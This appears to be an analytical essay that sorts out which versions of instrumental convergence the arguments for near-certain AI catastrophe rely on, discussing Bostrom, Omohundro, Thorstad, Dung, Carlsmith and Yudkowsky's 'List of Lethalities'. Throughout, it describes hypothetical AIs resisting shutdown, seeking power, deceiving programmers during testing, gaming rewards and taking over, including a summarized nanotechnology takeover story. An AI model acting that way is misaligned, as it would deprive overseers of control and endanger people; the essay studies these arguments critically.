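# Which instrumental convergence claims the arguments for near-certain AI catastrophe rely on

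## Arguments that AI will almost certainly end in catastrophe

Many researchers worry that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humanity, but most of their estimates leave a substantial chance of avoiding this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) collected several: about 20% from Elon Musk; 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic; and 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who added that anybody giving such a number is "just making a wild guess". A smaller group holds that catastrophe will follow if companies use anything like their present methods to build machines much smarter than people. Its best-known members are Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley; Nate Soares, MIRI's president; and Rob Bensinger,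 who has written some of the plainest summaries of the group's case.

Arguments that AI catastrophe is plausible and arguments that it is nearly certain use much of the same reasoning, but the latter need stronger premises. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a survey of the philosophical literature, advises readers to treat the usual arguments as aiming to show that catastrophe is plausible, not that it is very probable. A premise that holds for only some AI systems, or that has even odds of being true, may be enough to support an estimate like that of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who put the risk by 2070 above 10%, but it will not support an estimate of 99%. A high-confidence argument is one whose author claims that it supports a probability of 99% or close to it.

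### How sure the authors are

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the start of the post, which called it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 New York Times profile, opens with the reporter recalling that Yudkowsky gave a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter.

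Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In its central sentence, which The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies* prints in full, they write that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The sentence includes no percentage. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the institute's position paper, makes the slightly softer claim that, under the same condition, "the expected outcome is human extinction". All three men put their names to that text when it reappeared on the forum LessWrong as Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues' *The Problem* (2025).

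Writing alone, Bensinger (2023) hedges more, calling the situation "extremely dire, but not hopeless" in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He wrote that he was not totally confident things would go badly, since otherwise he would not be trying to solve the problem. He also did not expect a quick overview to make readers as confident as he was.

The events of 2026 do not seem to have moderated anyone's views. In September, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's handle) and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, subtitled "One Year Closer", and reviewed a summer in which AI agents got loose inside OpenAI and hacked other companies. The following month, Soares was asked on a podcast whether the chance that humans will be gone in ten years is above one half. He answered "More than 50% that we don't have a decade", as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google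 engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

That forecast answers a different question from "everyone will die". It covers only the next ten years, so it has to include the chance that superintelligence arrives later or that governments stop it. Soares still hopes they will: "I don't think it's inevitable." He is nearly certain that catastrophe follows *if* someone builds superintelligence by roughly current methods. He compared this confidence to facing Magnus Carlsen at chess, where he would be sure of losing and unsure only which piece would deliver mate. Yudkowsky's 99.5% is broader because it also includes his doubt that anyone will prevent superintelligence from being built.

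### Superintelligence, goals and misalignment

In these texts, superintelligence means AI that substantially outperforms humans at everything, including science, business and war. MIRI expects AI to pass through the human range quickly, partly because of hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. The program AlphaGo Zero set a precedent by going from no knowledge of Go to surpassing every human player in three days. An AI that improves its own software might also get better at improving it, a feedback loop that I. J. Good named the "intelligence explosion". Bensinger uses a slightly lower threshold, an AI that can reason across all the hard sciences, and expects such a system to overtake human scientists immediately or very soon after.

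These arguments don't require an AI to have consciousness or feelings. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an artificial agent roughly as a system that has goals and beliefs about the outside world and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only as a means. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose final goal is to prove theorems. It might come to want money purely as a means of paying for research assistants and for computers to search through possible proofs.

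A system is *misaligned* when it has goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. This happens easily in reinforcement learning, in which developers let a system try a task without telling it how, score the result and adjust the system toward higher scores. The score may reward the wrong thing. Developers who wanted a program to win a boat race scored it on in-game points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing. A system can also learn unintended behavior when the score rewards the right thing. Researchers trained another program to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields, and kept doing so in places without monsters, where the effort was wasted.

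Misalignment comes in degrees, and neither of those programs endangered anyone. Writers who consider catastrophe almost certain think the same sort of failure would be lethal in a superintelligence.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends what he calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, including calculating the decimals of pi forever. The thesis answers the obvious objection that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to kill people over a silly goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and on that definition the thesis is hard to deny. He can even grant that there are moral facts which would move any fully rational being, because a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever further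 faculty it takes to grasp them.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that an AI able to threaten humanity would need a richer intelligence that includes reflecting on its own goals, and that such an AI might well abandon an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom points out in a footnote that it does not establish how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. It also does not establish which goals the systems that companies train will end up with, so anyone who says those goals will be bad has to argue for that separately, from how training works.

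### Where instrumental convergence comes from

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same instrumental goals useful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the first well-known version. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published February 2008) claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

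Omohundro presented the argument in March 2008 using the example of a chess-playing robot (transcript in Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). The robot picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Improving its own software would help it in every later game, so it will try to do so. It needs to know exactly what its goal is to do this safely, because a careless change could leave it pursuing a different one. It will also remove its own inconsistencies, because they waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy and ending up no better off. An agent without such inconsistencies behaves as though it were maximizing the expected value of a *utility function*, a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is.

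The worrying drives come at the end of this chain. The robot will protect its utility function, because a future self with different goals would do little to further its present ones. (Omohundro allowed for odd exceptions, such as an agent that gives itself a taste for revenge so that others will believe its threats.) It will resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off. And it will collect space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them helps with "almost all goals".

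Omohundro moves quickly from claiming that an action would serve the robot's goal to claiming that the robot will take it. There is little reason to doubt this step for the chess robot, which has one goal and no reason to care about anyone it hurts. Years later, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) summarized the self-protection argument by saying that if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". That is hard to dispute for an agent that wants only to play chess, but it is less clear what follows for a system with many goals, some of them about the people who run it. Omohundro's own conclusion was also fairly mild. He wanted designers to be very careful and to build in human values, and he thought this could turn out well.

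Bostrom named instrumental convergence and gave it its standard definition. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent in the sense that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and circumstances, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He thus infers a prediction about what agents will do from a claim about what would help them.

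Bostrom's claim about how many agents would pursue these goals also varies. One sentence before the definition, he writes that the goals are "likely to be pursued by almost any intelligent agent", but in the definition he writes "many". His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in a post on the thesis by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, uses the phrase "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents".

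Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue whatever is useful for a wide range of goals, because the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognize its instrumental reasons and act on them. But an agent can recognize a reason to do something and have better reasons not to. Money is useful for almost any goal, for example, but very few people rob banks to get it.

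Bostrom qualifies nearly every item on his list of convergent instrumental goals. Intelligence is not always worth the resources it uses. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain once it has fixed itself to a rock. Gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to do it easily, or that have rivals of similar strength. His strongest claims concern what he calls a *singleton*, a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition. Such an agent might keep acquiring resources even if its final goal were only to make 32 paperclips, because it could always use them to check the paperclips again, provided that checking had no relevant drawback and the agent had no better option. The danger from his machine that computes pi is also conditional, since the machine turns on humanity in a situation where it expects more digits from destroying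 people than from cooperating with them.

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom emphasized the word "power". Tarsney notes that later writers adopted it, and that it covers most of the listed instrumental goals, since survival, resources, information and better thinking all make an agent more able to get what it wants. The arguments about catastrophe now mostly use this broader term.

### The argument in five steps

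The high-confidence texts vary in order and emphasis, but they share a skeleton.

1. *Companies build very capable systems.* These systems outclass humans at science and strategy, and they pursue goals. MIRI thinks goal-directed behavior very likely in a superintelligence. Tarsney, who is far less pessimistic, also expects people to build increasingly agent-like systems, because a machine that can carry out a complex plan by itself can replace human labor.

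2. *The systems' goals are not ours.* Developers train on behavior and cannot directly install the goal they have in mind. Nor can they safely collect the most relevant data. Bensinger observes that nobody can train an AI against killing people by showing it real cases in which it did so.

3. *Power serves those goals.* This is where instrumental convergence comes in by name. Humans enter the picture as possible threats to the system's plans and, as Bostrom remarks in a footnote, as physical resources.

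4. *The systems take power.* They act on the reason they have, and they go far enough to kill or permanently disempower humanity. Stopping at a larger budget or a few extra servers would not be a catastrophe.

5. *We cannot stop or correct them.* The systems may have a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority over everyone else to take control of the world. They may also have behaved well during testing and changed only after release, so that people discover the problem too late.

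These arguments rely on instrumental convergence more than their single mention of it by name suggests. Systems will take power only if they would choose to after weighing the risks and their other goals, so it is not enough that power would be useful to them. Resistance to shutdown is also on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists of convergent instrumental goals. How many systems a convergence claim has to cover depends on what goals training produces.

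Concluding that catastrophe is nearly certain takes a stronger claim about power-seeking than concluding that AI is very risky. In Tarsney's reconstruction of the case for worry, agents tend to seek power by default, and developers cannot be extremely confident before release that they have trained this tendency out. If superhuman power-seeking would also be disastrous for humanity, then building such agents is very risky. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone will die, which requires more than the possibility that developers fail to remove the tendency. Developers would have to fail almost every time, or at least once in a way that nobody could undo.

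The philosopher David Thorstad objects that arguments for AI catastrophe need a much stronger convergence claim than the one their defenders usually support. Which version does each step of these arguments need, and has anyone defended it?

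## Five claims that go by the name of instrumental convergence

Suppose the owners of a furniture company put a very capable AI in charge and tell it to make the business succeed. Someone who invokes instrumental convergence might be making any of at least five claims about this AI and others like it. The claims run roughly from easiest to hardest to defend.

The *usefulness claim* is that power would help achieve a wide range of final goals. Power would plainly help the furniture AI, which could buy better machinery with more money, plan better with more computers, and set its own prices if it controlled the supply of timber. Most of these things would also help an AI running a hospital or a charity. The claim holds even for an AI that never tries to gain power.

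The *overall-incentive claim* is that taking power is the agent's best option, given the downsides, the risks and everything else it values. Breaking into a competitor's computers would help the AI sell furniture, but its owners might find out and replace it, or it might care about dealing honestly. Either could make the break-in a bad choice. Carlsmith, as Tarsney quotes him, infers from the usefulness of power that agents have an incentive to seek it "other things equal", but other things often aren't equal. Whether the claim holds also depends on how much power is involved. Asking the owners for a bigger budget has almost no downside and may well be the AI's best move, even if overthrowing the government is not.

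An agent can also have an incentive and fail to act on it. The *pursuit claim* is the prediction that a wide range of capable agents would in fact seek some power. Even if buying up the timber supply would serve the furniture AI best, all things considered, it might not think of doing so, or its training might have left it with a fixed habit of asking the owners before every large purchase. Such lapses should become rarer as AI systems get better at planning. This is the sensible part of Bostrom's argument that more intelligent agents are more likely to act on their instrumental reasons. Conversely, an AI that earned high scores in training for expanding might keep acquiring rivals out of habit when this no longer served any of its goals.

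The *catastrophic pursuit claim* adds that a wide range of capable agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. The furniture AI might buy a rival, lobby against timber tariffs, ask for more computers and then stop. It would be seeking power, but not enough to disempower humanity.

The last claim, the *near-universal claim*, is that nearly every sufficiently capable system that companies build by present methods would do this, given the chance. If a hundred companies each put an AI in charge, and thirty of these AIs would take over the world if they could, that would surely be a wide range, and a horrifying one. But the near-universal claim would be false, because the other seventy would not. How reassuring this is depends on how many such systems people build. A single system would probably not try to take over, but with all hundred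 running, one successful attempt could end humanity.

Writers use the name "instrumental convergence" for several of these claims. Bales and colleagues define the instrumental convergence thesis as a claim about usefulness. *Alignment report reviewer questions* describes the "traditional instrumental convergence hypothesis" as the much stronger claim that, for the vast majority of objectives, the best course of action involves seeking power in ways the developers did not intend. This is an overall-incentive claim. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, reads Bostrom and Omohundro as predicting that an AI will want the things on their lists, even if we know nothing about its other desires.

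### Thorstad's charge

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's definition in two at the word "implying". The first part, which he calls Goal Realization, is the usefulness claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second part, which he calls Goal Pursuit, is the pursuit claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.

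Thorstad thinks Goal Pursuit is much harder to show than Goal Realization, because it is about what agents will do, while Goal Realization is only about what would help achieve a goal. An agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad writes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits to bending these scruples sometimes, but he would not abandon them even for a great deal of money.

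Goal Pursuit would still not be enough for an argument about catastrophe, because it doesn't specify how much power the agents would seek. Thorstad therefore adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is the catastrophic pursuit claim. Here too he compares AI with people. He wants his monthly salary, so he pursues money. Far fewer people pursue great power in ways that seriously harm others, and "precious few" seek total and permanent control over humanity. Most people would fail if they tried, but Thorstad thinks most normal people also find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing.

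These examples show that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. They are much weaker evidence about what AI will do. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he cares about people, and the two sides disagree in large part about whether AI systems will care about people.

The argument he has in mind is Joe Carlsmith's. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave it six premises, all of them about what will happen by 2070:

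1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in the relevant ways.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned systems of this kind will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
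6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Instrumental convergence supports two of these premises. In Thorstad's reconstruction, people defend premise 4 by saying that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and premise 3 by saying that it is hard to think of useful goals for which power would not be valuable. He argues that premises 5 and 6 require Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which the usual defenses do not establish. He then looks for the missing support in the tendency of training to produce misaligned goals and in a group of mathematical theorems, and finds neither sufficient.

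Thorstad may be asking for slightly more than Carlsmith's argument needs. Premise 4 is about *some* misaligned systems, while Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of intelligent agents. If companies deploy thousands of systems and only a handful seek power, premise 4 could be true even if Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false. Carlsmith also states each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that his version drops this assumption. But Carlsmith's argument still depends on how much power the systems seek, because systems that seek only somewhat more than they should don't support the step from premise 4 to premise 5.

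Thorstad's charge is that these writers have left a step undefended. He concludes that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though he allows that those he examines may not represent every argument there is. He does not try to prove the claim false or accuse anyone of deliberately swapping one claim for another. In a forum comment on his critical writing, he describes this as the objection that a claim "has not been adequately supported". He adds that when he calls arguments inconclusive, he means to let readers decide for themselves how badly the arguments fare.

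An objection like this weakens Carlsmith's argument only somewhat. His estimate rose after he released the report in April 2021, but it is still low enough to allow for an unproven premise. A high-confidence argument can't allow for one, but Thorstad doesn't examine any argument of that kind. His bibliography contains nothing by Yudkowsky and lists Soares only as co-author of a formal paper from 2015, which Thorstad criticizes in a longer version of the article. Whether the high-confidence texts leave the same premise unproven depends on what they claim, and Bensinger, for one, explicitly states a strong version of instrumental convergence.

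Thorstad has been making this objection since 2023, when he criticized Carlsmith's report in "Exaggerating the Risks", a series on his blog Reflective Altruism. He called the two claims Likelihood of Goal Satisfaction and Goal Pursuit, and described the first as nearly trivial for sophisticated agents. More power would help a toddler or a toad achieve its goals, he wrote, but it doesn't follow that either is disposed to try to disempower humanity. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), a working paper, makes the objection mainly against the theorems. It already divides Bostrom's definition in the same way, and the 2026 article is a later version of it. Gallow draws a similar distinction and calls one of the claims the Convergent Instrumental Value Thesis, according to *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a forum post that follows his analysis.

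### What the quoted authors go on to argue

Thorstad supports his charge with a footnote quoting three works that define instrumental convergence purely as a matter of usefulness: the survey by Bales and colleagues, a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, and a book chapter by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. The quotations fit his description, but an author who defines the thesis weakly may go on to defend something stronger. Thorstad's wording allows for this, since he writes that later authors assume *or argue* that usefulness leads to pursuit.

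Bales and colleagues mostly assume this step, though cautiously. Right after their definition, they write that, given the thesis, "we might expect" sufficiently advanced goal-directed systems to pursue the subgoals in question, but they offer no separate argument for that expectation. However, they are surveying a debate, and they end by calling the question of whether AI systems will seek power unsettled, so it would be unfair to say that they rest a prediction of doom on this step.

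Ngo and Bales use a formulation, which they attribute to Bostrom, on which some instrumental goals are useful "for achieving almost any final goal". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, an earlier paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), has nearly the same definition but goes from usefulness to pursuit within one sentence. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" and take it to imply that even a system with a goal as simple as fetching coffee "would pursue survival as an instrumental subgoal".

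The same paper also has better evidence for the pursuit claim, based on what training rewards. It cites a 2023 finding that language models fine-tuned to maximize their reward in a game take the most power-seeking actions. It also warns that penalizing power-seeking may make it harder to see. Seeking power often produces useful results, which earn rewards, so a system could learn to do it discreetly or wherever nobody is watching closely. If that is right, some AI systems will seek power whether or not they reason from final goals to means. But seeking more power in a game is very different from trying to disempower humanity.

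Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, is the exception among the three. The definition that Thorstad quotes begins a longer argument that misaligned AI would try to do this. In Dung's view, an AI that optimizes for its final goals will pursue an instrumental goal if it believes that the goal is achievable and useful, and that the expected downsides are relatively small. An AI capable of disempowering humanity would be smart enough to recognize that it could, and that doing so would be useful because it would gain enormous resources and remove a likely source of interference. The downsides, which Dung measures by the AI's own final goals, would typically be small, because a sufficiently capable AI might not need to devote much to the attempt. Dung concludes that the AI will try once it is sufficiently certain of success.

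This is an argument for catastrophic pursuit by misaligned systems, with the overall-incentive claim as an intermediate step. Dung has not simply mistaken usefulness for pursuit, though Thorstad may still find the argument unconvincing.

Dung also replies to Thorstad, who asked in 2023 why so few people try to disempower everybody else if convergence leads to massive power-seeking. Dung answers that no human is able to, that some plausibly would if they were, and that others would not because they care about the rest of humanity and so are already "aligned" with it. Dung takes more seriously the idea that human motives are a messy mixture, in which almost any trait, even a dislike of being the center of attention, might keep a person from seeking power. Dung concedes that if AI minds are like that, we cannot cleanly infer massive power-seeking. But Dung suspects that they will be tidier,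 because in standard reinforcement learning the reward appears to fix the system's final goal. Dung adds that even in a messy mind, instrumental reasons might outweigh the other traits.

The suggestion that reward fixes a system's final goal is the weakest part of this reply. The program that kept collecting shields where there were no monsters had not simply adopted its developers' scoring rule as its goal, and an AI that picks up several goals and habits in training might have goals as untidy as a person's. Thorstad could have pressed this point. His 2026 article notes that many arguments from usefulness to pursuit assume that AI systems optimize for goals, often by something like maximizing expected utility, and says that this may not be obvious. But it then sets the issue aside, although Dung's argument depends heavily on that assumption.

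### Strong claims about a narrow class of agents

Dung's argument is also *conditional*, because it covers only misaligned systems. Conditional claims are easy to confuse with weak ones. "Most AI systems would like a slightly larger budget" is weak, because wanting that is harmless. "Every AI that cares only about profit, and could take over the world unopposed, would do so" covers far fewer systems but predicts something drastic about them. To predict catastrophe, someone who could defend the claim about profit would only need to add that companies will build such an AI and put it in a position to take over unopposed. They would not need a convergence claim about intelligent agents in general.

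Thorstad recognizes this and sets out a version of the argument in two parts: humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and misaligned agents would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree. The argument works only if "misaligned" means the same thing in both parts. He imagines a system that places slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. It counts as misaligned, and companies may well deploy many systems with flaws this small, but there is no reason to expect such a system to overthrow humanity.

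The second part becomes believable if misalignment means something more extreme. Thorstad suggests it might mean "catastrophic underweighting", where a system sees far less wrong with disempowering humans than it should, or "rapid swamping", where a system values something else so highly that enough of that thing would outweigh the harm of disempowering humans. Either definition makes it much harder to show that companies will build misaligned systems.

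Suppose a new system has a 99% chance of being misaligned in some way, and 30% of such systems would try to take over. Or suppose it has only a 30% chance of being *severely* misaligned, and 99% of severely misaligned systems would try. If no other systems would try, the chance that this one does is about 30% in both cases. Narrowing the definition of misalignment moves the doubt from one premise to the other without reducing it. To get a 99% chance, both numbers have to be above 99% on the same definition of misalignment.

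Dung's argument runs into this problem. Dung counts a system as misaligned if it does not try to do what its designers want, and makes a good case that systems misaligned in this broad sense are coming. But Dung then applies the reasoning about takeover to virtually every misaligned goal. If an AI disobeyed its designers but cared a great deal about people, disempowering them would go strongly against its own goals, so one of Dung's conditions would fail. The argument works much better for systems that give human interests little or no weight. To reach near-certainty, Dung would have to show that companies will almost inevitably build such systems.

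Instrumental convergence might also be "true but irrelevant", as Bales and colleagues point out, if the goals that AI systems actually acquire are not typical of all possible goals. Human intentions, training materials and the limits of the technology will all constrain those goals. The same point can help the pessimists, since training could reliably produce dangerous goals even if most possible goals were harmless. Bales and colleagues therefore advise both sides to pay more attention to the goals that future systems are likely to have.

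A claim can also be limited to agents in certain circumstances, rather than to agents with certain goals. Tarsney, responding partly to recent skeptics, concludes that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He adds that the idea may not help much with prediction, because we can't always tell which options would give an agent more power without knowing something about its final goals. He finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about such agents, so they can reasonably rely on this narrower claim. They would still need to show that a superintelligence would prefer taking control to leaving it with us.

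## What Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" takes for granted

In June 2022, Yudkowsky wrote MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 "lethalities", or reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI) is on course to kill everyone. AGI here means AI that can reason about as wide a range of subjects as people can. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong user lc still considers the list Yudkowsky's most authoritative explanation of his views.

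Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" assumes instrumental convergence rather than arguing for it. In point −3, the first of three preliminary points, he assumes that readers already know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are "and why they're true". He writes that those who don't need a different introduction. He also says people have told him to stop arguing for these ideas, because the part of the audience they care about is already convinced.

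"Instrumental convergence" can mean at least five different claims, and Yudkowsky doesn't specify which one he is assuming. Bensinger remarks in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that the list emphasizes specific technical problems over the basics, which is a reasonable choice. But a reader who accepts that money and computers are useful for almost any goal will think they have granted the assumption, and three items later Yudkowsky claims that an unaligned AI kills everybody on Earth.

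Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for success in point −2. He would settle for a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. He does not ask for an AI that shares human values exactly, or for a proof that it is safe. He thinks present techniques are not on course to meet even this low standard. In point −1, he adds that none of this is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

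Such a low standard makes his conclusion much harder to establish. If alignment meant perfect agreement with human values, it would be easy to believe that companies will fail, but people could survive many of the failures, such as Thorstad's imaginary AI that cares slightly too much about green tea. By Yudkowsky's standard, that AI counts as aligned. So when he claims that present methods will not produce aligned AI, he means that almost any sufficiently powerful system built by those methods would kill everyone. This is the near-universal claim, strengthened from loss of control to extinction. Because it is the list's conclusion, he can't also use it as a premise.

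### Sorting the items

The table groups the 43 items by the convergence claim that each one needs to make its own point.

| Items | Subject | Convergence claim needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4–8, 36 | How capable AI will become, the race to build it, and why we can't contain it | None |
| 2, 3, 9, 10 | Running a powerful AI that is not aligned | Nearly every such AI would kill everyone |
| 11, 12, 15 | Whether good behavior in safe conditions will survive a large gain in ability | None |
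| 13, 14, 31 | Deception and attacks that appear only once an AI is powerful | Some capable AIs would deceive or attack people |
| 16, 17, 21, 22 | Which goals training instils | None |
| 18–20 | AIs that strongly optimize a reward signal or human ratings | Nearly every AI of this kind would kill everyone |
| 23, 24 | AIs that accept correction and shutdown | For almost any goal, resisting shutdown is the best option |
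| 25–30, 32, 33 | Reading an AI's thoughts and checking its plans | None |
| 34, 35 | Several superintelligences at once | Practically all of them would rather divide the world without us |
| 37–43 | The state of AI safety research | None |

By this count, 29 items need no convergence claim. Item 1 is about ability. Yudkowsky takes the speed at which AI surpassed humans at Go as a sign that AGI will not stop at the human level, as does MIRI's position paper. Items 4 and 5 are about competition. The chips that run AI are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving, so he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He argues that building a weak, safe system would not help, because it wouldn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

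Yudkowsky concludes in item 6 that somebody must use AI for a *pivotal act*, a large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips used for AI, though he says he does not advocate this. He argues in item 7 that any AI able to act on that scale would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and in item 8 that abilities carry over from one task to another, so a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

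Yudkowsky often writes in these items about AI "destroying the world", but his points don't depend on what AI wants. They would also apply to a cheap kit for making plague viruses, which wouldn't have to want anything. More and more people would be able to afford one, a weaker kit would protect nobody, and someone might need to do something drastic to stop the spread.

Critics dispute several of these items. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided, because aligned AIs could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up safety research and demonstrating the risks. lc thinks that item 8 "just turned out to be wrong" in the way that matters, since companies spend billions of dollars training models in particular skills, which then improve much faster than the rest. Several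 commenters disagreed, and one pointed out that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers. People could have these disagreements even if they agreed completely about power-seeking.

The race could also let Yudkowsky rely on a weaker convergence claim. Suppose only a third of unaligned AIs would try to kill everyone, but six companies each built an unaligned AI. The chance that at least one would try is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91%. This assumes the six are independent, but companies using the same methods would probably build similar AIs. It also ignores the possibility that the harmless ones would protect us. Yudkowsky doesn't make this argument in the list, where he writes as though any single unaligned system would be fatal.

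### "If it didn't want to not do that"

In item 2, Yudkowsky describes how a powerful AI could defeat humanity with little more than an internet connection. The AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

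Almost all of this is about ability. But Yudkowsky introduces it as the way a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone "if it didn't want to not do that". The item therefore needs a convergence claim, because an AI that has no objection to killing people still needs a reason to do it. It would not need one if he had written "if it wanted to". Plenty of people have no objection to killing ants, but they leave most anthills alone because they have no use for the ground.

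To conclude that an AI that doesn't mind killing everyone would do it, Yudkowsky needs the premise that killing everyone is the best option for practically any such AI. An AI that cares only about proving a certain theorem by Friday, for example, would have to expect the proof to go better with everybody dead. Maybe it would, since people might switch it off before Friday, but attacking them might also take too long for it to meet the deadline.

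This premise is easy to miss. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, from August 2022, eight members of the alignment team at Google's AI lab DeepMind gave their views on every item in the list. Item 2 was among those they agreed with most. However, the survey's short title for it was "Unaligned superintelligence could easily take over", and the summary underneath, which some respondents used instead of the original, mentioned only ability. One respondent noted that the claim depended heavily on the words "sufficiently high". Similarly, *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a reader's condensed version of the list, describes a misaligned AI that "could cause human extinction". Many people who agree that such an AI could do this might hesitate to say that it would.

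Item 3 has no such conditional clause. Yudkowsky writes there that "unaligned operation at a dangerous level of intelligence kills everybody on Earth", so people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". He gives five examples of a dangerous level, such as an AI smart enough to build nanotechnology and pay somebody to assemble the ingredients. All five describe what the AI is able or authorized to do.

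Whether the claim is plausible depends on what "unaligned" means. If an AI is unaligned only when it leaves no survivors, as point −2 suggests, then item 3 is true by definition, and Yudkowsky has to show that companies will build such AIs. If an AI is unaligned whenever it has goals its developers didn't intend, it is easy to believe that companies will build one, but then item 3 is a sweeping claim about what such AIs would do. One of the DeepMind respondents saw the same problem with the word "dangerous", writing that if it just means that failure implies extinction, "then this statement is a truism".

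Two later items rely on the same claim. In item 10, Yudkowsky argues that developers can't train an AI by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, because they would be dead. In item 9, he compares a powerful AGI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents this. Physics explains why a core melts down, but the comparison relies on instrumental convergence to explain why an AGI would be dangerous by default.

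Christiano objects to item 3 for a different reason. He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. Two of the DeepMind respondents endorsed this objection. Christiano also finds the nanotechnology story very unlikely. He argues that by the time an AI could do all that, earlier AIs would have either killed people "in more boring ways" or radically advanced human research. Neither objection is about whether an unaligned AI would want to take over.

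### Deception, rewards and alliances

Yudkowsky's warning about testing needs a weaker claim about instrumental convergence than his prediction of catastrophe does. He predicts in item 13 that superintelligent systems will show problems that weaker ones don't, such as acting aligned to fool their programmers. Item 14 gives the example of an AI that first seriously considers killing its programmers when it is able to. He adds in item 31 that nobody can rely on an AI's behavior to settle something it might want to deceive them about. If even some capable AIs would act like this, good behavior in tests is weak evidence of safety. Showing that an AI that passes the tests will almost certainly kill us would require a much stronger claim.

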